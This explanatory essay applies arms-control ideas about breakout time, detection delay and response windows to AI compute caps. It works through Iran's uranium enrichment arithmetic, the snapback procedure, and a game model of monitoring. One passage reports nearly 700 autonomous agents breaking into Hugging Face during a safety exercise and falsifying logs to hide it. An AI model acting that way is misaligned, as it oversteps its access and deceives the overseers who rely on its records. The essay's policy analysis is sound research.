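# Breakout time and response speed in enforcing resource caps on fast-acting AI agents

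## Resource caps, breakout and the time needed to respond

A resource cap is an agreed upper limit on what a party may hold or use, such as AI chips, computation used to train AI models, energy or factories. States have had caps on weapons and nuclear material for decades, and researchers now propose similar ones for AI. Every such cap raises the question of whether the other parties can stop a cheater before it has won. Arms-control negotiators answer this by comparing the time the cheater needs with the time the others need to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on this comparison, and its negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

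For AI, one detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. The cap is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

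No government has adopted resource caps on AI, which exist only in drafts and models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. By November, President Trump was saying that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Practical experience with caps therefore comes mostly from nuclear arms control.

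Parties that fear each other can still prefer a cap to a race. When one side builds up to protect itself, the other responds in kind, and both may end up less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to this dilemma for two countries developing AI. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from an open race, mostly because racing raises the chance of catastrophe. If only one country advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The same reasoning may extend to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals on their own. An agent whose goals require only a limited amount of computing power or energy has little to gain from winning a race for resources and could lose everything if a rival wins, so it might prefer a guaranteed share. This is an extrapolation from reasoning about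 incentives, not from any observed agreement among such agents.

The cap is only a promise unless the other parties can take the payoff of 3.2 away from a cheat. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that states must catch defectors quickly and reliably. Weak monitoring deters cheats less, gives each party more reason to cheat first in case the others do, and makes a cheat harder to stop. Verification also matters before anyone signs, because the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell that the others comply, according to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as a party's ability to attest to the actions of another, which for AI includes the size of its computing resources.

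### Breakout and sneak-out

Breakout is an attempt to gain a decisive advantage by exceeding a resource cap faster than the other parties can respond. An advantage is decisive when the lead is too large for the other parties to stop or reverse, and the size required depends partly on their own resources. Breakout time is the time from the start of the violation to the point where the advantage becomes decisive.

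Breakout time depends on which event is chosen as the end point. For Iran, it was having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that Iran would still have had to convert the uranium gas to powder and then metal, assemble the device and fit it to a missile, which the association expected to take several months or longer. An earlier end point gives a shorter breakout time and some margin for error. For AI, the end point could be when the cheat has assembled the chips, finished a training run or put the new model to use, and these would give quite different breakout times.

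A breakout at declared sites happens more or less in view, while in a sneak-out the violator works at hidden, undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association, US intelligence agencies thought a sneak-out was the more likely route for Iran. Baker found that an earlier nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but that outsiders discovered the weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon.

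The work around Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes an AI counterpart. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They stop work on more capable models in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume five years later. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the deal and the United States enforced the plan competently. This 80% interval reflects the planners' judgement, not a measurement.

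However, a secret site with one percent of the world's computing power will normally need longer to reach an advantage than a country that turns all its declared data centres to the task at once. A sneak-out therefore tends to lengthen both the time the violator needs and the time others take to notice, and it isn't obvious in advance which grows more.

### One timeline

The enforcers' response time is the sum of three delays. Detection delay runs from the start of the violation to a finding that the other parties accept as reliable, which may come well after an analyst first notices something odd. Decision delay runs from that finding to a decision to respond. Execution delay runs from the decision to when the response takes effect, for example when the chips are actually off.

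Take a violation that needs 12 months to succeed, and suppose that detection takes 3 months, decision 2 and execution 1.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The violation starts |
| 3 | The other parties accept a finding as reliable |
| 5 | They decide to respond |
| 6 | The response takes effect |
| 9 | Detection deadline: any finding after this comes too late |
| 12 | Without a response, the violator gains a decisive advantage |

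The response time is 6 months, half the 12-month breakout time, so the cap holds. The response window is the time between detection and decisive advantage, here the 9 months from month 3 to month 12. The detection deadline is the latest date on which the others can detect the violation and still respond in time. They need 3 months to decide and act, so the deadline is month 9. The length of the window matches the date of the deadline only because detection takes as long as deciding and acting in this example. If the others had detected the violation in month 10, their response would have taken effect in month 13, a month after the violator gained a decisive advantage.

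The basic condition is then:

detection delay + decision delay + execution delay < breakout time

Since the 1980s, arms controllers have judged verification by whether it leaves enough time to respond. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for the United States, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). The Carnegie Endowment (2020) sets the deadline as the point before the cheating party gains a strategic advantage. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass concluded from almost forty years of experience that no other standard could keep a verification system workable, because treating every infraction as equally grave fuels political disputes that make the standard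 unsustainable.

Nitze's test can miss a party that creeps over the limit a little at a time, because there is no obvious month 0. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, later added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

The response half of the test has received less attention than the detection half, although a plan to enforce a cap needs both. A 2009 article in the Foreign Service Journal listed three questions for judging whether an agreement is verifiable. The last is whether any remedies can reverse the damage in time. Ifft, in a working paper for the arms-control project Deep Cuts, wrote that effective response is probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and cited North Korea, Iraq and Iran. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, also leaves open what triggers a response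 to a detected violation.

Gan applies the condition to a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader's detection delay plus an "implementation delay", which has to cover everything between the alarm and the response, must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. In this model, the leader responds by restarting its own programme. (If the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up, the leader can restart then without having detected anything.) A government can presumably restart its own laboratories faster than it can shut down somebody else's, so the execution delay may be short, but both countries are then racing again. Gan's "response window" is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay, which is the detection deadline in the terms above.

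### Two speeds

The condition compares two speeds, so a cap can still hold when AI makes both breakout and response faster. Suppose AI cuts the breakout time in the example from 12 months to 4 and the response time from 6 months to 2. The response still takes half as long as the breakout, so the cap holds, but the margin shrinks from 6 months to 2. The cap is at risk when the violator speeds up more than the enforcers do. If breakout falls to 4 months and better monitoring cuts detection to 1, but governments still take 2 months to decide and 1 to act, the response also takes 4 months and arrives just as the violation succeeds.

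The decision may speed up less than any other step, at least where governments insist that people make it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cited by VOA, said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement records this. If the understanding holds, any military response to a violation would include at least one step at human speed.

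A violator's speed depends first on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer runs. Researchers measure the work that went into one model in FLOP, and the stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Training makes a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Gan notes that the same chips can do either job. This can create a compute overhang, which is installed compute that an agreement keeps from being used for AI development but that a violator could switch to that use at once.

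An overhang can grow even while everybody complies. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a year into a pause there is four times as much of it. In the model, this cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 8.61. Better algorithms add to the problem because they reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out. The parties therefore have to lower the cap over time to keep covering the same danger, and smaller facilities are harder to find.

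The second source of speed is AI that does AI research. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which then speed it up further. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the first half of that progress takes about 15 months. These figures are assumptions chosen to match the AI Futures Project's worked example, not a forecast. But if progress followed a similar pattern, an outsider who judged a violator only by the quality of its models would see it halfway to the goal with three months left, which is the time the others need to decide and act in the example above.

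### Caps on states and companies, and caps among AI agents

A cap can have two kinds of parties, and the evidence about each differs greatly. The first kind is states that agree on limits for themselves and for the companies that run AI systems on their territory. The AI may be very fast, but human institutions sign, cheat and respond, and nuclear arms control offers a real track record. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems of each type he studied, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so the record is encouraging but rather thin. He finds the comparison with AI plausible because both kinds of treaty must restrict governments and firms, protect secrets, and track equipment that also has peaceful uses. He also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI as long as they treat its dangers as a low priority.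 Models such as Gan's and estimates such as the one for Plan A also apply to agreements between states, but they rely on many assumed inputs.

In the other setting, the AI agents are themselves the parties. They hold the resources, agree on the limit, and might also watch for violations and punish them. There is no treaty history for this setting and there are only a few relevant incidents, so most analysis extends reasoning about states. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Those agents had not agreed to any cap, so the episode is evidence about how agents act together and conceal their actions, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether they would keep an agreement.

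## How the Iran nuclear deal set a one-year breakout time

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped Iran's uranium enrichment in return for lifting most international sanctions. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran's breakout time depends on how much enrichment work a bomb's worth of uranium requires, how much of that work Iran has already done, and how fast its centrifuges can do the rest.

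### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, where each stage enriches the output of the one before. The process produces much more depleted uranium, known as tails, than enriched uranium.

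Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They start by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

This is the value function, in which ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero for an even mix of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction. Separation turns one mixed stream into two purer ones, so the total value goes up, and the separative work is the size of that increase:

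SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

The quantities are in kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb and calls this a "significant quantity". Suppose a plant makes 27 kilograms at 90% from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. It then needs 5,893 kilograms of feed and produces 5,866 kilograms of tails. A kilogram of product has a value of 1.76, a kilogram of tails 5.77 and a kilogram of feed 4.87, so the work is:

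47 + 33,853 − 28,691 ≈ 5,200 SWU

A plant that leaves 0.4% in the tails needs only about 4,600 SWU, but it uses up almost 7,800 kilograms of natural uranium.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, uses a round 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the last months of the talks. Iran then had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first-generation model, the IR-1, and the latest version performed about 1 SWU a year. Dividing the work by the rate gives the breakout time:

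5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 machines × 1 SWU a year) = 0.56 years, or six to seven months

Older IR-1s produced as little as 0.75 SWU a year. At that rate the same plant would need almost nine months, so a modest disagreement about each machine's output can change the estimated breakout time by more than two months.

But Iran didn't have to start from natural uranium. It had a large stock enriched to 3.5%, and most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes before that point, because the plant has removed most of the unwanted uranium-238 by then. The 5,893 kilograms of natural uranium in the example shrink to 757 kilograms at 3.5%. Starting from those 757 kilograms takes about 1,900 SWU by the formula, instead of 5,200, and 9,000 machines can do 1,900 SWU in two and a half months. Heinonen estimates three months. By the time uranium reaches 20%, about 90% of the work is done, according to the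 Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

Heinonen's estimates show how the number of machines and the stock combine:

| IR-1 centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Using the stock of 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 | 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 6,500 | 9 months | 7–8 months, if Iran keeps only 500 kg of the gas |

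### How the deal reached 12 months

In July 2015, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. It also held about 7.6 tons of low-enriched uranium as gas. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, put the breakout time at two to three months if Iran used all its installed machines and its stock. The deal restricted both:

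- Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1s, all at its Natanz plant, for ten years. About 1,000 more could stay at Fordow, but Iran could not enrich uranium there for 15 years.
- It could not enrich above 3.67% for 15 years.
- Its stock could not exceed 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years. That is about a quarter of what one bomb requires.
- It had to take out 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges, which experts thought three to five times as efficient as the IR-1. For eight and a half years it could test single machines of newer types, but not collect any enriched uranium from them.
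- Surplus machines, and the pipes and pumps that connect them, went into storage under IAEA seal.

The formula roughly matches the Obama administration's estimate of about 12 months. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contain about 200 kilograms of uranium, and enriching them to 3.67% took about 940 SWU, which leaves about 4,270 SWU. The 5,060 machines would need just over ten months at 1 SWU a year each, or thirteen and a half months at 0.75. *Uranium* explains that the administration's estimate was based on the IR-1s' past performance, which was well below their theoretical capacity, and on cascades that Iran had not arranged for making weapons-grade uranium. The United States reportedly ran IR-1s of its own to test such assumptions.

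The one-year breakout time depended heavily on the stockpile cap. Without it, 5,060 centrifuges fed with 3.5% enriched uranium could have done 1,900 SWU of enrichment in four and a half months.

The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. After ten years, Iran could start replacing its IR-1 centrifuges with better ones. The Arms Control Association expected breakout time to stay above 12 months through year 13, because Iran would have to remove an equivalent amount of older capacity for each new machine. The Belfer Center guide predicted that it would fall gradually from year 11. For year 15, some of the guide's contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months and others a few weeks. After year 15, the limits on enrichment would end.

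The 12 months also exclude the time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. Former US officials have said this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the whole path to a bomb at about two years, including six months to produce the uranium. The later steps are easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, so enforcers have good reason to set their deadline before those steps begin.

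The one-year figure also doesn't cover hidden sites. The International Crisis Group argued that virtually every country that sought nuclear weapons in the previous three decades tried to do so covertly. Iran declared Natanz and Fordow only after Western intelligence agencies had exposed them. The group warned that fixating on breakout draws attention away from transparency and monitoring, the main safeguards against a covert "sneak-out". The deal therefore had inspectors track uranium from the mine onwards for 25 years and monitor centrifuge production for 20, so a secret programme would have needed its own supply of nearly everything.

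### What the others could do in a year

The inspectors would probably notice a violation at declared sites quickly. They had daily access to the enrichment plants, instruments measured enrichment levels in real time, and the seals on stored machines would alert the IAEA to tampering. Heinonen thought inspectors would detect an open violation within two weeks at worst. The IAEA's Board of Governors would need another week or two to act, for example by referring Iran to the UN Security Council.

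Inspectors would need much longer to establish concealment. They would collect environmental samples and wait at least two months for the results. If these showed higher enrichment than Iran had declared, a second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. Given the breakout times he had calculated, Heinonen thought this would leave only three or four months to act. He also pointed out that Iran's stock of 3.5% gas had stayed above the 7.5 tons agreed in an interim deal of November 2013, and that nobody had stopped this small breach.

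The deal had a separate procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request for access. If they failed, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Opponents criticised the 24-day total because they wanted access "anytime, anywhere". The Arms Control Association replied that Iran would never have accepted unrestricted access to its military sites and that inspectors didn't need it.

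The main penalty was the return of UN sanctions, known as snapback. A Reuters explainer by Nichols, *A Breach of Iran Nuclear Deal Could Trigger Sanctions Snapback*, sets out the fastest route:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| The joint commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 |
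| The Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 |
| Total | 65 |

The last step reversed the Security Council's usual voting rule. The Council normally needs a majority and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could protect Iran. Under the deal, it needed the same vote to keep sanctions off, and if it did not act within 30 days, the old sanctions came back. A single party could therefore take the process to the end, although the parties could agree to extend the earlier steps.

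Suppose Iran had cheated at a declared plant and hidden it, and the other parties had waited for the Board before starting the dispute process. Three months of sampling, two weeks for the Board and 65 days of procedure add up to about five and a half months, leaving more than six of the 12 months. Sanctions would then be back in force, but the centrifuges would still be running. Sanctions stop enrichment only if the government under pressure gives in, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. That time is execution delay, and it comes after the 65 days, which are mostly decision delay.

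Military force has a shorter execution delay, at least against a plant whose location is known. Kahl argued in *Inflection Point* that after any agreement the United States would have to keep the will and the capability to stop a detected breakout, by force if necessary. Whether a year is long enough depends a good deal on which response the enforcers plan to use.

### Why a year

During the talks in March 2015, a reporter asked a senior US official why the negotiators had picked one year instead of nine or 15 months, according to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015). The best-known public explanations give the purpose of the breakout time but don't derive its length from measured delays.

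One of the earliest mentions of a one-year breakout time came from Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. He said in an interview that a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility" and that he thought the White House would accept such a deal. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* describes this as a compromise that the administration would "settle for". By October 2014 the one-year goal had become the official position. Secretary of State John Kerry said the goal was a breakout time of at least a year, which would give the United States and its partners the opportunity to respond.

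Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reported that Samore thought breakout time made no sense as a basis for the negotiations but expected it to be the test for any deal anyway. "It's a political fact of life," he said. The one-year figure therefore looks like a round number that was long enough for a military response and that both sides could plausibly accept, rather than the output of a model.

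Critics said a year was too short. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, the former CIA director Michael Hayden, Heinonen and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh wrote that after a first sign of cheating, several intelligence agencies would have to validate the information, and it could be months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to present a case to the president. They thought detection alone could take up much of the year before negotiations began.

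### The dispute over the number

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank run by the former weapons inspector David Albright, calculated that the deal would give a breakout time of seven to eight months rather than 12. Its estimate was shorter mainly because it counted centrifuges that Iran had put into storage but could reinstall after breaking the deal.

At 1 SWU a year each, the 5,060 IR-1s would need about ten months to do the 4,270 SWU of work that remained under the caps. If Iran took four months to reinstall its 1,008 stored IR-2ms, and each then performed 4 SWU a year, the plant's capacity would nearly double. The remaining work would then take less than three and a half months, reducing the total to about seven and a half. This result depends heavily on the assumed four months. The deal's supporters stressed that Iran also had to remove the piping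 and pumps, so it could not simply plug the machines back in.

*Uranium* mentions other assumptions that led outside experts to shorter estimates. Iran might improve the IR-1, rearrange its cascades for weapons-grade uranium, or stockpile more than 300 kilograms before anyone reacted. It might also build a weapon with less than a significant quantity, a threshold the guide calls somewhat arbitrary. But breakout could also have taken longer, because Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium and could easily have run into technical trouble. Its leaders therefore could not rely on a precise breakout time either.

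The official estimate assumed a violator that mostly used the capacity it was allowed to run, while the Institute's assumed one that also brought back into use whatever else it could reach. For a cap meant to deter, the second assumption seems safer, because a government that has decided to break one limit has little reason to respect the rest. Storing equipment also leaves a party with more to bring back than destroying it would, even when the seals work perfectly.

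The Arms Control Association makes the more basic objection that breakout estimates mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Analysts often use worst-case assumptions and don't always state them. The public tends to take the estimate as the time needed to build a bomb, when it is only the time needed to produce enough uranium for one. This makes the threat look more immediate and can help justify a military strike. A country is also unlikely to risk war for one untested weapon, and producing material for several would take longer and give other countries more chances to notice.

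Its main point is that breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell to a fraction of what it had been, yet the US State Department assessed that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran announced its breaches to the IAEA in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. The association concluded that limits work best alongside diplomacy that gives Iran fewer reasons to want a bomb.

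This is a strong argument against treating a falling breakout time as proof that Iran is rushing to build a bomb, but a weaker one against using breakout time to design a cap. The other parties can't observe Iran's intent directly, and it can change in a day, whereas new centrifuges take months or years to build. They need to know how much time they would have if the intent did change. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* describes the measure as usefully quantitative and easy to compare across scenarios, but also as an over-simplification.

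### Iran's breakout time since 2018

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in steps. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5%, with more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and its stock had grown to 1,088 kilograms. Over the next few years it enriched uranium to much higher levels. *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported that in September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security put Iran's breakout time at a matter of days. By then Iran had slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of it, but the existing stock kept the breakout time very short.

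On 13 June 2025, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes* put the amount needed for one bomb at about 42 kilograms. Enriching that amount further to produce 27 kilograms at 90% takes about 80 SWU (calculated with the value function), less than 2% of the work needed to produce it from natural uranium.

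The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence agencies concluded that they had set Iran back by several months, and in May 2026, after a second war had begun in February, they had not changed that estimate, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. These assessments count the time to a finished bomb, so they are not comparable with the breakout times from the years of the deal:

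| Date | Estimate | End point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal took effect | 2–3 months | Uranium for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019, under the deal | About 12 months | Uranium for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Uranium for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| September 2023 | 12 days | Uranium for one bomb | Bernard |
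| Before the strikes of June 2025 | 3–6 months | Finished bomb | Ynet |
| After the strikes, unchanged in May 2026 | 9–12 months | Finished bomb | Ynet |

UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Britain, France and Germany used snapback after Iran failed to enter direct talks with the United States, resume full cooperation with the IAEA and clarify what had happened to its uranium stock, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The procedure could run in 65 days, but the sanctions returned more than six years after Iran's first breaches. Snapback was also close to lapsing, because *UNSC Res 2231* (2015), the Security Council resolution that gave the deal its legal force, was due to expire that October. The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back, and Iran responded by halting an inspection agreement it had made with the IAEA only weeks earlier.

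By August 2026, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year, and possibly "substantially less", according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could have weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks if it regained access to its stock and about 100 advanced centrifuges. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since 100 machines at 5 SWU a year each would do 80 SWU in about two months. With a large stock to draw on, Iran could leave more uranium-235 in the tails and finish in about five weeks. Satellite images showed no sign that it had resumed enrichment or tried to retrieve the material.

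The IAEA can no longer check the inputs to any of these estimates. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran has declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The agency also cannot report on the status of Iran's centrifuges, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted in June. The most recent public US intelligence estimate, nine to 12 months to a finished bomb, is half a year old and rests on little direct inspection.

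The strikes wrecked the plants, which lengthened the time Iran needs for a breakout. But they also ended the near-daily inspections that had made a breakout at declared sites easy to spot, so the detection delay is now unknown and probably much longer. The response window is quite possibly shorter than it was before the bombing.

### Rate, stock and know-how

The calculation for Iran has a general form:

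breakout time = (work the goal requires − work already stored) ÷ rate of work

The deal limited the rate of enrichment by restricting the number and type of centrifuges. It also limited how much enrichment work Iran could store, by capping the stockpile at 300 kilograms and the enrichment level at 3.67%. A limit on the rate alone would have left Iran free to save up low-enriched uranium for years and then enrich it to weapons grade quickly. After the strikes, the rate had fallen close to zero, but most of the work already done was still stored as enriched uranium in cylinders roughly the size of scuba tanks.

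A cap on AI would also have to deal with both the rate of work and the work already stored. The number of running chips sets the rate. A partly trained or nearly dangerous model is stored work, and it is much easier to copy and hide than uranium gas. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, which they can't do with a model, so the comparison makes AI caps look easier to enforce than they would be.

Know-how affects both the rate and the amount of work. Iran learned to run better centrifuges after 2019, and limits on machines or material could not remove that knowledge. The Arms Control Association similarly said of weapon design that restrictions can add time but "cannot undo that knowledge". But after Israel had killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, Albright said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", meaning that a country can lose the practical skill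 to make a design work. Even so, a party that has built a capability before will usually rebuild it faster than it did the first time, and a breakout time calculated before it learned will be too long.

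## How much monitoring a short breakout time requires

The Iran negotiators chose a one-year breakout time without publishing any calculation of how likely inspectors had to be to catch a violation within that year. Gan does this calculation for a pause in AI development, finding the least monitoring that would make cheating not worth the risk and the most that the parties would be willing to pay for. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped derive and check the algebra, but the main formulas are short enough to check by hand.

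### The four payoffs

The game uses the illustrative payoffs from Gan's security dilemma. A country gets C if both cooperate by pausing, R if both race, T if it breaks out and the other never responds, and S if it waits while its rival advances. To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 and strategic control over what comes afterwards is worth another 4. The countries split the value of control evenly unless only one of them advances. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

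| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out, with no response | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race. Each would gain 1.5 if both cooperated, and 0.9 of that would come from the lower risk of catastrophe. A separate game model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

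### The chance of catching a cheat in time

Gan treats detection as a random process. At every moment, the other country has the same small chance of finding a secret programme, and it makes m findings a month on average. A finding is useful only if it comes in the w months before the detection deadline.

To get the chance of detection, divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of no finding in one interval is 1 − mw/n, so the chance of none in the whole window is (1 − mw/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−mw). The chance of catching the cheat in time is therefore:

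1 − exp(−mw)

At 0.1 findings a month and a 12-month window, for example, it is 70%.

If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are racing, so the cheat gets R. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is no better than C:

exp(−mw) × T + (1 − exp(−mw)) × R ≤ C

The cost of monitoring drops out, because a country pays it whether or not it cheats. Solving for m gives the deterrence condition:

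m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperating. With Gan's payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring this slow can still deter cheating, even though the average finding would come long after the deadline. Findings arrive at random, so there is a 32% chance that one comes within the 12 months. That chance is enough to deter a cheat who risks losing 2.2 (the difference between 3.2 and 1.0) to gain 0.7 over cooperating.

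### What the parties would pay for

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, where 27 is another figure that Gan assumed. A country that refuses the agreement gets the race payoff, R, so it accepts only if this reduction is no more than its gain from cooperating, C − R = 1.5. Therefore m can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

The deterrence condition and this limit meet at a window of 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a 12-month window, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and keeps 1.64, which beats racing. With a six-month window, it would have to pay 1.72 and would keep only 0.78. The monitoring would still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. (Because compute growth shrinks the window during a pause, an agreement can start out affordable and stop being so.)

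The figure of 27 covers only resources. Gan notes that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control differently. They argue that the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Inspectors who count chips, for example, may also learn which sites to attack. The game leaves out this security risk, and including it would lower the amount of monitoring that the parties accept.

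### A one-week window

If AI progress becomes so fast that countries must find a violation within a week to respond in time, deterrence requires 0.383 / 0.23 = 1.7 findings a month (a week is 0.23 months). That is about 30 times the highest rate the countries would accept. In Gan's units, monitoring at this rate would lower each country's payoff by 45 to protect a gain of 1.5.

The multiple of 30 depends on the assumption that twice as many findings cost twice as much. This seems reasonable for human inspectors, who need twice the staff to make twice the visits. It is less obvious for sensors in data centres, where most of the cost may be in designing and installing them, and hourly readings may cost hardly more than monthly ones. A one-week window becomes affordable if the cost per unit of monitoring falls from 27 to 0.9.

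Assuming a constant detection rate also overstates how quickly inspectors can find a violation, because it allows a finding in the first hour, while many real methods have a minimum delay. Results from the environmental samples in Iran took two months, so the samples could not have revealed anything within a week, however often inspectors collected them.

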